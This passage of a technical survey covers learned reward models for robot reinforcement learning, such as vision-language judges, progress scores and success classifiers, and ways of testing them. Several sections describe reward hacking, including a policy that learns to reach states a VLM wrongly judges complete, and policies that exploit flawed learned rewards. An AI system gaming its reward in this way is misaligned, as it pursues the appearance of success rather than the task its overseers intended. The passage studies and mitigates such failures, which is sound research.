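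GVL shuffles a video's frames so that the model has to estimate task completion from what each frame shows. The prompt starts with the video's first frame as a reference, because many robot videos look just as plausible in reverse, and then presents 30 frames in random order. The model gives all the completion percentages in one answer, so each estimate can build on the earlier ones. When the model scored frames separately, its estimates on one robot dataset had almost no relation to the true order.

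The same procedure can detect failed attempts. These often contain repeated or irregular movements, so their frames are hard to put back in order. GVL sorts the frames by their percentages and counts the attempt as a failure if the rank correlation with the true order is below 0.5. On six simulated two-handed tasks, this method was correct 71% of the time, or 75% with one example in the prompt. Asking the VLM a direct yes-or-no question was correct 62% of the time, and only a third of the attempts the VLM accepted were real successes.

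As in the VIP experiments, Ma and colleagues used the scores to weight real demonstrations. In ten trials per task, the weighting raised the number of successes on four tasks, left it unchanged on one and lowered it on two. Successes fell from 6 to 4 for opening a drawer and from 7 to 4.67 for removing gears, where partial success counts. On both tasks the overhead camera showed too little detail, and the estimates were poor.

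GVL works much less well with openly available VLMs. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that these models understand the video but are bad at writing numbers. Their method doesn't generate any text. It presents the video up to the current moment, states that the robot completes the task, and reads the probability that the model's next word is "True":

r = ln p("True" | video so far, instruction)

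If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2, r rises from −2.3 to −1.6. On successful recordings from 33 robot datasets, the rank correlation between score and frame order was 0.22 for GVL and 0.87 for TOPReward, both using the same open 8-billion-parameter model. TOPReward also scored slightly higher than Robometer, a reward model trained on robot data. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TOPReward did worse than GVL, possibly because Google's interface puts every prompt into a chat format. A score that rises with time would also do well on this test, so Chen and colleagues checked separately that the result depends on the instruction.

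They also weighted demonstrations by the exponential of the change in r, much as in the VIP experiments, but with an upper limit. Without further scaling, the weight is the probability of "True" after an action divided by the probability before it, so an action that doubles the probability gets a weight of 2. On six real-robot tasks, the weighting raised success rates, in one case from 7 to 10 out of 10. As with GVL, the policies learned from recordings, so these tests don't show how reliable the score would remain if a policy were trained to maximize it.

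### Rewriting the question after reward hacking

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a policy using a VLM's judgments directly as the reward. A simulated arm had to place a nut on a peg, and Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, judged at every step whether it had done so. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The VLM often judged the task complete too early, for example while the arm was still picking up the nut, and the policy learned to reach these wrongly rewarded states.

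Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the VLM unchanged and rewrites its instruction before the policy starts training. It needs three to ten demonstrations with labels that mark when the task is complete. The program cuts each demonstration off at every frame, which turns one recording into many finished and unfinished examples. A second VLM receives the current instruction, its error rates, a demonstration and five misjudged clips, and proposes a new version. The program keeps the new version if it raises the score

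score = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

The factor of 0.01 is small because false successes do much more harm than missed ones. On the task of putting a can in its container, the original instruction accepted every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones, for a score of 0.739 + 0.010 = 0.749. The best rewritten instruction accepted 68.8% of the finished clips and no unfinished ones, for a score of 1.007. An instruction that made the VLM answer "no" every time would score 1.000, almost as high. To avoid ending up with such an instruction, Gumbsch and colleagues repeated the search ten times and used the best result.

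The rewritten instruction for the can required it to sit stably in a compartment, with the gripper motionless and no longer touching it. With such instructions, success rates on four simulated tasks rose by as much as 40%, and performance at pushing a mug under a coffee machine came close to that achieved with the true reward. A real robot learned to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and level with that achieved using a reward based on a hand-set position check.

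Stricter instructions also make the VLM reject more successes. For fitting a square nut on a peg, the share of finished clips it accepted fell from 33.3% to 6.7%, so most successes would get no reward. These error rates were measured on the same demonstrations used to choose the instruction, and may be worse on the policy's own behaviour. The demonstrations contain unfinished work but no completed mistakes, such as a can in the wrong container, so the search doesn't test whether the VLM would reject such mistakes.

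Some of the instructions also refer to incidental details of the scene. The one for the mug requires a small green dot to be visible, and another calls a blue stick red because that wording produced better verdicts. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction could stop working if the visual conditions change.

### Agents in games and on computer screens

When an agent works on a screen, its judge can use the same screenshots and needs no extra camera. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, plays three-dimensional games from the screen image with a virtual keyboard and mouse. It first learned from human play, but in a new game it can improve without further human demonstrations. A Gemini model sets it tasks and scores its attempts, and the agent trains on the scored experience.

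*DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou et al., 2024) trained an agent to carry out instructions on Android phones, using a VLM's verdict on the screenshots as the reward. The agent's success rate rose from 17.7% after imitation to 67.2% after reinforcement learning. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang et al., 2024) found that automatic judges of this kind agreed with reference verdicts 74.4% to 92.9% of the time, depending on the benchmark and the judge. Both studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026.

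While the agent still fails often, many of its rewards can be for failed attempts even if the judge's error rate is fairly low. Suppose the agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, and the judge accepts all 20 successes but also one in ten of the 80 failures. The agent then receives 28 rewards, 8 of which (29%) are for failures.

### The cost of asking

A large model is slower than a policy. If each judgment took one second, judging a million steps one at a time would take 11.6 days, and a robot that acts ten times a second would spend most of its time waiting. Gumbsch and colleagues queried their VLM at every step solely to demonstrate reward hacking, and consider such frequent queries infeasible on a real robot. The systems in this section reduce this delay in different ways.

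| System | When the pretrained model runs |
|---|---|
| VLM-RM | On every image, in batches of 3,200 across four graphics processors |
| RoboCLIP | Once per episode |
| RL-VLM-F | On 40 to 100 image pairs every 1,000 to 5,000 steps |
| GVL | On recordings, 30 frames at a time |
| TOPReward | On recordings, once for each sampled moment |
| Demo2Reward | Once per episode |

CLIP can score every image because encoding an image without generating text takes little compute. RL-VLM-F needs a text-generating model but uses it sparingly. On the drawer task, it queries the model for 40 comparisons every 4,000 steps, while the small network supplies all the rewards. That still came to 20,000 comparisons, several times the 5,500 that people made for each Atari game. On the cloth task, limits on the use of GPT-4V allowed only 500.

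Because a single yes-or-no verdict per episode gives the policy little to learn from, Demo2Reward relies on reinforcement learning methods that also learn from demonstrations. It also shows the VLM only five frames per query and asks for a one-character answer, which made the VLM about ten times faster. On two tasks, this led to better policies than showing the full video or also asking for an explanation. A version of the VLM with four times as many parameters did not substantially improve the policy and sometimes made it worse.

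## Reward models trained for robots in general, 2025–2026

General VLMs often classify near misses as successes, and success classifiers need retraining for every new task. Since 2025, several groups have tried to avoid both problems by fine-tuning pretrained networks on recordings of many robots doing many tasks. Each resulting reward model takes a video and a written instruction, and can score tasks it was not trained on.

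The main obstacle is that most robot recordings show successes. Laboratories collect them to train policies by imitation, so they keep the good attempts. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robots, is typical. A reward model trained only on successes, with elapsed time as the label, can learn to raise its score as the video runs, even when the robot is failing.

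### Failures made from recorded successes

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, made failures by playing parts of successful videos backwards. Their program picks a random frame i in a video of T frames, keeps everything up to that frame, and then adds the preceding k frames in reverse order. The target is t/T up to frame i and falls after that:

target for reversed frame t = (i − t) / T

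For example, a 100-frame video might show an arm picking up a cup. If the program rewinds 20 frames from frame 60, the target rises to 0.60 and then drops to 0.40, and the clip looks as if the arm grasped the cup and then let go. The program also pairs videos with instructions for other tasks and sets the target to 0 throughout.

ReWiND's reward model is a small network on top of frozen image and text encoders. It trains on about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own workspace, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment. Only the first frame of each video carries a position marker. When Zhang and colleagues marked every frame, the rank correlation between scores and time on successful videos of new tasks rose from 0.79 to 0.85. But the model became worse at ranking failures, near misses and successes, and that correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. The network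 had probably learned to predict rising progress regardless of what the video showed. Leaving reversed videos out of the training data had a larger effect, lowering the ranking correlation to 0.56.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates examples of a robot skilfully doing the wrong task, whereas reversed videos show progress being lost. It keeps the original video and changes the instruction. A VLM describes a successful recording in detail, and a language model proposes other instructions that the video would satisfy only partly or not at all. A final automatic check discards doubtful examples. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on the shelf, and a failure if it was to clean the pot. *RoboReward* also creates examples of unfinished tasks by cutting successful videos short and keeping the original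 instruction.

Each example has a score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). The 45,072 training examples also include recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people scored the attempts of real robot policies. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-VL on these examples, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. To measure what the artificial failures contributed, they retrained the smaller version without them. The table gives the average error in points on the five-point scale.

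| Artificial failures in the training data | Error on all test episodes | Error on RoboArena episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Changed instructions only | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Neither | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The improvement from 1.450 to 0.845 is large, but the test set contains human-checked artificial failures made by the same program as the training ones. The ablation therefore partly measures how well the training failures match the test failures. On RoboArena, where the failures come from real policies, training on artificial failures made almost no difference. All three versions had already trained on natural failures from that type of robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether artificial failures help with the natural failures of other robots.

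### Recorded failures and comparisons

*Event2Reward* points out that reversing or repeating frames can't produce a situation that the demonstrations don't contain. If no demonstrator knocked the cup over, no edited video will show it lying on its side. Shortened videos and changed instructions have the same limit. Recordings of real failures do contain such situations, but these recordings are hard to label. A robot may get halfway through the task, lose its grip on the cup and recover a little, and it's unclear what progress score each moment should get.

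Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, avoided these labels by comparing whole attempts. Nobody needs to know how far a failed attempt got to say that a successful attempt at the same task is better. Their model, built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, has three outputs:

- **Progress.** After each frame, the model spreads its probability over ten ranges between 0 and 1, and the average is the progress score. For expert recordings, the target is the share of time that has passed.
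- **Success.** Also after each frame, the model estimates the probability that the task is complete. The target is 1 for the final frame and 0 for all earlier ones.
- **Preference.** Given two videos and an instruction, the model estimates which video carries out the instruction better.

The training loss is the sum of the losses for the three outputs. The comparisons pair successes with failures, videos of the requested task with videos of other tasks, and normal videos with reversed ones. Both videos in a pair always have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. The preference output isn't used during policy training, because the policy supplies one video at a time. But all three outputs share one network, so learning to compare attempts can also improve the progress scores.

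Comparisons can also use recordings with unreliable time labels. Some operators keep recording long after the task is finished, which would teach the model that a robot at rest is still making progress. Liang and colleagues used the collections with the worst of this problem only for comparisons. For the others, they checked ten recordings per source to find where the task ended.

Robometer's training set has 1,059,370 recordings of people and 21 kinds of robots. Different camera views of the same attempt can count as separate recordings. About 140,000 recordings come from collections that mix good and bad attempts, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated. Real-robot recordings from these mixed collections make up only about 4% of the training set.

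The table shows how well three versions of the model ranked attempts that failed, partly succeeded or succeeded, recorded in settings outside the training data. A score of 1 means perfect order, and 0 means no relation to the true order.

| Training | Ranking score | Average gap between final scores of successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons but no failed recordings | 0.54 | 0.24 |
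| With comparisons and failed recordings | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Most of the improvement came from the comparisons, even without recordings of failed attempts. In another test, ReWiND's simple trick of reversing videos contributed more than the recorded differences in quality, even with a million recordings. Removing the reversed videos lowered the ranking score from 0.64 to 0.48, while removing the pairs of better and worse attempts lowered it only to 0.59.

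A comparison of whole attempts doesn't show when progress was lost, and a reward at every step depends on exactly that. *Event2Reward* takes its comparisons from within a single attempt. Its dataset starts from about 100,000 recordings of real robots, in which a VLM and human annotators marked where progress stalled, fell or recovered. When a cup slips and the robot later picks it up again, the score in between should be lower than both the score before the slip and the score after the recovery:

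loss = max(0, p − min(p_before, p_after) + m)²

Here p is the score while the cup is lost, and m is a margin set in training. If the scores before and after are both 0.6 and m is 0.1, a score of 0.7 for the fallen cup incurs a penalty of 0.04, while any score up to 0.5 incurs no penalty. The annotators don't have to decide how much progress remains after the slip. Time labels from ordinary successes still set the overall scale.

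### Signed steps between two states

Robo-Dopamine, the process reward model that divides a task at human-marked keyframes, estimates the change between two states. Tan and colleagues trained it on 35 million examples from about 3,400 hours of video. Each example has a "before" state and an "after" state, along with the task description and images of the start and the goal. The label, called a hop, compares the change in progress Φ with the largest change possible in that direction:

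hop = (Φ_after − Φ_before) / (1 − Φ_before) for a gain

hop = (Φ_after − Φ_before) / Φ_before for a loss

Going from 0.5 to 0.75 covers half the remaining distance, so the hop is 0.5. Going from 0.5 to 0.25 loses half the progress made so far, so the hop is −0.5. Reversing the order of two frames from a successful video gives a negative hop, which applies ReWiND's idea to pairs of frames.

The division keeps the reconstructed progress between 0 and 1. At a progress of 0.9, a mistaken hop of 0.2 gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, whereas a model that predicted plain differences would reach 1.1 with the same error. Small errors can still add up over a long episode, so the system averages three estimates of progress: one built up step by step, one measured from the start image and one measured from the goal image. On three real-robot tasks, using only one of the estimates lowered the success rate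 by 15.0 to 22.5 percentage points. An optional check compares the start and goal estimates. If they disagree strongly, the situation is probably unfamiliar, and the system largely ignores the new estimate.

Robo-Dopamine also has to be adapted to each new task with one demonstration. Without this adaptation, the success rate on the same three tasks fell by 21.8 percentage points, because the model sometimes rewarded bad actions and penalised good ones.

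The finished score serves as the potential in the shaping formula. Robometer discourages hovering near the goal more simply. In its single-task robot experiment, the reward at each step is the progress score, minus 1 until the robot succeeds. Ten steps at a score of 0.9 then total −1.0, while one step at 0.9 followed by success at a score of 1 totals 0.9. ReWiND adds a success bonus to the raw progress score and ends the episode when the robot succeeds, so hovering can earn more reward than finishing unless the bonus is large enough.

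These systems also differ in who or what decides that the task is complete. ReWiND relies on a person, who has to reset the scene anyway. Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed threshold on the progress score didn't work, because the range of scores varied between new tasks. Robo-Dopamine uses such a threshold after adapting to the task. Robometer ends the episode when its separate success output gives a probability above 0.6. SOLE-R1, a model that reasons over video, is the only source of reward, so no other signal can correct its mistakes.

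### Learned progress against learned success

RoboReward gives a score from 1 to 5, a choice based on an experiment in simulation. Lee and colleagues trained VLMs to predict three kinds of reward from videos of whole episodes: success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, and progress in five levels. They then used each model to fine-tune pretrained policies on three manipulation tasks. Both progress rewards worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward, but the success-or-failure reward worked much worse.

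The true reward in this experiment was also either 1 or 0, so policies could learn well without partial credit, and the weakness must lie in the learned judgments. A likely reason is that a wrong yes-or-no judgment produces a larger error in the reward. If a near miss that deserves a 4 gets a 5, the reward is too high by a quarter of the scale. If a yes-or-no judge accepts the same near miss, the reward is too high by the whole scale, and the policy is rewarded as if it had succeeded.

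Learned yes-or-no rewards can still work. Luo and colleagues' robots reached 100% success with yes-or-no classifiers, but a person supplied demonstrations, corrections and extra images of failures. Five levels are also easier for people to label consistently than a continuous scale, and using them here barely reduced performance.

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared three reward models built from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. One estimates progress, one classifies whether the task is complete, and one predicts which of two frames is nearer the goal. They trained all three on the order of frames in 24 datasets of robot, human and simulated recordings, without artificial failures like those in ReWiND or RoboReward. They then used each model as the reward for fine-tuning a pretrained policy in simulation.

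| Reward | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Frame comparison | 56.6% |
| Task completion | 57.0% |
| Progress | 58.9% |
| Sum of all three | 55.3% |
| Simulator's true reward | 60.7% |

The progress model again scored higher, but the evidence is weak. Even the true reward improved the policy by only five percentage points, leaving little room for differences between reward models. Each figure is also an average over five evaluations of one trained policy. Those evaluations typically varied by about two points, and another training run could change the order. In the same test, Robometer reached 57.4% and RoboReward 53.4%, below the starting policy. The progress model did at least as well as these two models, which were trained with artificial failures, but the range of scores is too narrow to be a good test of whether such failures matter.

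Wu and colleagues queried the reward model every ten steps and reused the last score for the steps in between. A progress query took about 0.36 seconds, while a frame comparison took about seven seconds because the model first wrote a short explanation.

### Fine-tuning policies that already have some skill

On real robots, these reward models have mostly improved policies that had already learned from demonstrations. Lee and colleagues started with a diffusion policy trained on many recordings from the same type of arm. A diffusion policy generates actions by gradually refining random noise. They fine-tuned the policy with DSRL, which trains a small network to choose the starting noise. Because the noise determines the action, the small network can steer the robot towards the better actions among those the large policy already produces.

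The arm had to move a toy monkey onto a towel and pull a drawer open, and neither setting was in the reward model's training data. It received a single reward at the end of each episode. The table shows success rates over 20 trials and includes a comparison with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained to reason about robot scenes.

| Source of the reward | Move the monkey | Open the drawer |
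|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward led to eight more successes than Gemini on the first task and seven more on the second. It fell short of human rewards by five and two successes, so part of that gap could be due to chance. RoboReward also made smaller errors than Gemini on recorded episodes.

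How well these results generalize depends on the starting policy. A policy that succeeds in one trial out of twenty can already approach the monkey, close the gripper and move towards the towel, so the reward model only has to pick out the better attempts among fairly sensible ones. A policy trained from scratch would spend most of its time in positions that no demonstration contains, where the model's scores are least reliable and there may be no success to reward.

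Liang and colleagues also used DSRL, keeping π0, a large pretrained robot policy, frozen. One task was to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The other was to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. A VLM split the second task into its two stages, and the reward model determined when to switch from the first to the second. Training took 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, and people only had to reset the scene.

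| Reward model | Bowl | Corn, then lid |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20% | 20% |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 55% | 20% |
| Robometer | 85% | 70% |

RoboReward did worse partly because it often gave full marks when the robot moved the wrong object. The test also put it at a disadvantage, because it had been trained to give one score to a finished episode but here had to score every step, and a score of 5 ended the episode. Each step was therefore another chance to stop on a false success. Robometer had a separate output trained to decide when to stop. The result is good evidence for Robometer as a complete system, but weaker evidence about which training data were better.

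Robometer can also improve behaviour without training a policy. When it ranked several possible futures generated by the world model DreamZero, success on another task rose from 20% to 70%.

ReWiND started with weaker policies. Zhang and colleagues pretrained a policy for two robot arms on ten demonstrations per task, then trained it with reinforcement learning for an hour on each of five tasks. Average success rose from 12% to 68%, while an earlier video-based reward model raised it only from 8% to 10%. Two of the five tasks had been in the training data. The other three had visual clutter, a new arrangement of objects or an unfamiliar phrase, "fruit-colored object". In simulation, ReWiND reached 79% success on eight new tasks, where training with only the success bonus left the success rate near zero. But the method did not help a policy that confidently carried out the wrong task, partly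 because unlearning that behaviour took too long.

Robo-Dopamine achieved the highest success rates, but it used a demonstration of each task and a person in the loop. Tan and colleagues report an average of 95.2% on eight real-robot tasks after about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour. An existing method with a success-only reward reached 68.0%, and imitation of 50 demonstrations reached 9.8%. In simulation, the final success rates were almost the same, at 81.0% with the progress reward and 79.9% with the success-only reward. Policies trained with the progress reward learned faster, however, needing 395 attempts instead of 560 to reach 80% of their final success rate.

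Labelled stalls and slips appear to help with precise work. After 30 minutes of training on three insertion tasks, the policies in *Event2Reward* succeeded in 60.0% of trials, compared with 37.8% for Robometer and 23.3% for a success-only reward. On three easier tasks, starting from π0, the success rates were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%, respectively. Event2Reward had first adapted to each task using demonstrations and recorded attempts.

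Large Reward Models has no comparable results from online training on real robots. Wu and colleagues collected 60 attempts per task with an existing policy and scored them with the progress model. They put several copies of the best attempts in the training set, cut others off shortly after their highest score, and discarded the worst. The policy learned by imitating what remained. The table gives success rates over 60 trials. "Untrained VLM" means the same Qwen3-VL without the extra reward training.

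| Task | Before | Attempts chosen by the untrained VLM | Attempts chosen by the progress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

The trained model improved all four policies, while the untrained one made two of them worse. As with GVL and TOPReward, the policies learned only from recordings, which is a less demanding test than online training.

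### Learning a value function from recorded outcomes

In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6, a robot policy trained with a method called RECAP, which learns a value function from the recorded outcomes of attempts. The value function predicts how an attempt will turn out. Liang and colleagues describe it as a distance-to-goal value function that encodes task progress, so its output can resemble a progress score.

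Suppose a robot has tried 100 times to put a bowl on a table, and the records show only which attempts succeeded. The robot held the bowl firmly in 90 attempts, and 80 of those succeeded. Its grip was loose in the other ten, and two of those succeeded. A simple value function fitted to these outcomes gives the firm grip a value of 0.89 and the loose grip 0.20. Tightening a loose grip therefore raises the value, which identifies it as a good action even though nobody has scored either grip.

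The advantage is that no reward model has to recognise success in each new attempt, so the policy can't gain by producing failures that look like successes. The value function can still be wrong, but unlike a frozen reward model, it is corrected by further training. If it overrates a position, the policy will go there more often and fail, and the next round of training on those recorded failures will lower the estimate.

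In exchange, a person or a sensor has to record how every attempt ended. This is not much work for a single task. RoboReward's robot test ran for 6,000 steps per task, with at most 70 steps per episode, so a person had to judge at least 86 episodes for each task. The policies trained on those judgments performed best. Labelling hundreds of tasks this way is a much larger job, which general reward models are meant to remove. The values also depend on the policies that made the recordings. The loose grip scores 0.20 because those policies rarely recovered from it, and a more skilful policy might recover most of the time.

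## Testing a reward model on recorded behaviour

The most direct way to test a reward model is to train a policy on it and count how often the policy succeeds. That takes hours of robot time for each model, and if the policy does badly, the learning algorithm may be at fault. A successful policy can also hide an error in the reward model. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a reward model that has learned to rank C above B. The policy trained on it still goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the worst outcome. Researchers have therefore developed tests that compare a reward model's outputs on recorded behaviour with a known answer before any policy is trained on the model.

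### The distance between two rewards

Two reward functions can give very different numbers and still favour the same policy. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does potential-based shaping. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores both kinds of difference. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

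C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + average of [γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

Lowercase letters describe one step, from state s through action a to state s'. Capitals stand for states and actions drawn at random, and the average is taken over many draws. Suppose shaping with a potential φ adds γφ(s') − φ(s) to the reward. The first term in the brackets then contributes −γφ(s') and the second contributes φ(s), which together cancel the addition. The remaining terms contain only the average of φ over all states, and they cancel one another.

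EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the correlation unchanged, so the distance doesn't depend on the reward's scale either. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

A small distance between two rewards is evidence that a learned reward is accurate only if the other is the true reward. The true reward is available in a simulator but not for a robot in a kitchen. Gleave and colleagues suggest that researchers without a true reward could compare several learned rewards and trust the largest group of similar ones. But models trained on the same recordings may produce similar rewards because they share the same errors.

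EPIC also can't assess a progress score that is used only as a potential. EPIC removes shaping, so it assigns a distance of zero whether the potential guides the robot well or badly. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies a further problem with learned rewards. The random draws combine states that never follow one another, so EPIC queries the model outside its training data, where the model's outputs are inaccurate. For a camera-based model, a draw might pair an image of a shut drawer with one of an open drawer as if they were one step apart.

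### Why a low error can still give a bad policy

The regret of a policy is the true return it loses compared with the best policy. Gleave and colleagues proved that, for the policy that is best under the learned reward,

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K is the largest factor by which any step is more frequent under either reward's best policy than in the test data. If one arm position makes up a thousandth of the test data and one of these policies spends all its time there, K is at least 1,000 and the guarantee is a thousand times weaker. Training tends to produce such policies because it steers them towards whatever the learned reward scores too highly.

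To demonstrate this, Gleave and colleagues built a faulty reward called Mirage for a simulated point that must go round a wall to a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table compares Mirage with two learned rewards. The last column shows the true return of policies trained on each reward. For comparison, training on the true reward gave −5.2.

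| Reward | Distance, random movement | Distance, expert movement | Distance, mixture of both | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned by adversarial imitation | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

EPIC predicted the results for both learned rewards, even when the researchers moved the wall for the final test. Measured on expert movement alone, however, Mirage looked almost perfect, although its policy was the worst of all. The expert never goes near the spot that Mirage rewards too highly, and random movement seldom gets that far. The mixture revealed the error because it often gets round the wall and then strays from the goal.

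*STARC* (2023) proves more generally that no distance built like EPIC can guarantee low regret relative to the range of returns a policy could get. The counterexample starts with a reward and its exact opposite, so the best policy for one is the worst for the other. Adding the same very large term to both, chosen to average zero over what can actually happen next, leaves each reward's ranking of policies unchanged but moves the correlation between the two rewards towards 1. This doesn't contradict the bound above, because that bound grows with the size of the reward.

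### Accurate predictions from the wrong features

Mirage was an artificial case, but ordinary training on comparisons can produce the same kind of error. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks. They tested the models on held-out comparisons and trained policies on the learned rewards.

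| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the correct reward rises as the spoon gets closer to the mouth, but the model had learned a reward that rises as the spoon moves towards the back of the head. In a simplified version, let d be the spoon's position in centimetres, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The correct reward is −|d| and the learned one is −d. If the spoon stays in front of the mouth in every recording, both rewards rank every pair identically, so the learned reward has zero error on these recordings. But when the spoon is 20 cm behind the mouth, the correct reward is −20 and the learned one is +20. A policy trained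 on the learned reward would therefore keep moving the spoon backwards after it reached the mouth.

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher total than it gave the policy trained on the true reward (277 to 124 for feeding), so the learning algorithm did not cause the failure. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the recordings contained too few examples of the spoon behind the head.

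These reward models received measurements such as positions and joint speeds, not images. Removing the irrelevant measurements greatly improved the policy on the arm task. An image contains far more irrelevant detail, which can't simply be deleted from the input. Tien and colleagues also found that accuracy on held-out comparisons was not strongly related to the policy's performance, and that some models with over 99% accuracy still produced bad policies.

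### The score of a clock

Researchers seldom have a true reward for every frame of robot video, so many test progress scores with value-order correlation. This measures how well the order of the scores matches the order of the frames in a successful recording, and it is 1 if every later frame has a higher score. Ma and colleagues used this kind of test for GVL, and the figure of 0.87 for TOPReward also comes from it.

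A basic flaw of the test is that a program can get a perfect score without using the images. For a 100-frame video of a robot putting a cup on a shelf, it can output 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00, and its value-order correlation will be perfect. In their survey of robot reward models, Liang and colleagues compared such a program with 26 real models that score every moment of a video. The program scored 1.000, and the best real model scored 0.929.

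A low correlation on successful videos reveals a problem, since a good progress score should mostly rise, but a high one shows only that scores rise when the robot succeeds. The cup never falls in these recordings, so the correlation doesn't show how the model would score the video if it did.

### Grading whole episodes

RoboRewardBench avoids this flaw by including failures. Lee and colleagues assembled 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot and had a person check the grade of each on RoboReward's scale from 1 to 5. A model watches the episode and predicts the grade. Its error is the average gap:

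error = (1/N) × sum of |predicted grade − true grade|

The table shows some of the 22 models. RoboArena, in the last column, supplies 1,000 of the episodes. The overall figure is an average across data sources, so the small ones count as much as RoboArena.

| Model | Error, all sources | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
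| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters (last) | 1.607 | 1.443 |

Newer versions have replaced the general models in this table. Errors also varied widely between robots and scenes, which the averages don't show. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one source and 1.366 on another, and the larger RoboReward model, which ranked first overall, had an error of 1.394 on recordings of a two-armed robot. A laboratory therefore can't assume the overall ranking holds for its own robot.

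An average error also doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. An error of 0.665 could come from a model that is one grade off in two thirds of episodes, or from one that gives a 5 to a complete failure in one episode out of six. The second model would be much more dangerous as a reward.

Lee and colleagues found that lower reward-model error goes with better policies. They measured a reward model's error at several stages of its training, using held-out episodes of three simulated tasks, and fine-tuned policies with each version. The correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.83, so accuracy accounts for about 69% of the variation in performance. The real-robot results for RoboReward and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fit this pattern, but they compare only two models.

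This seems to conflict with Tien and colleagues' results, but a likely explanation is that the policies started differently. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned policies that already had some skill, which stay close to the recorded behaviour used to measure the error. Tien and colleagues' policies could go anywhere, including behind the person's head. The versions in the 0.83 experiment were also all stages of one model, so accuracy may not predict performance as well across models trained in different ways.

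### Four ways for a score to be fooled

In November 2026, Liang and colleagues published the most detailed test so far, RRM-Bench-1K. Its 1,117 videos, recorded with up to three cameras, show learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five types of robot, so the failures come from real policies. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed, failed or undone. A program turned these marks into a true progress score that falls when a completed part is undone.

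Liang and colleagues selected four groups of videos, which they call contrast suites. Each group separates real progress from something that usually accompanies it:

- **Action and effect.** The robot makes the right movement but nothing comes of it, as when it wipes the table with an empty gripper or presses a switch that doesn't flip.
- **Constraints.** The robot handles an object skilfully but breaks the instruction, for example by putting a product in the wrong basket.
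- **Reversal.** The robot completes part of the task and then undoes it. In one video it shelves a book and later sweeps the shelf off the table.
- **Visibility.** The camera doesn't show the decisive part of the scene, although another camera often does.

The test covered 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general VLMs, and one commercial model that returns probabilities for fixed answers.

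#### Judging the finished attempt

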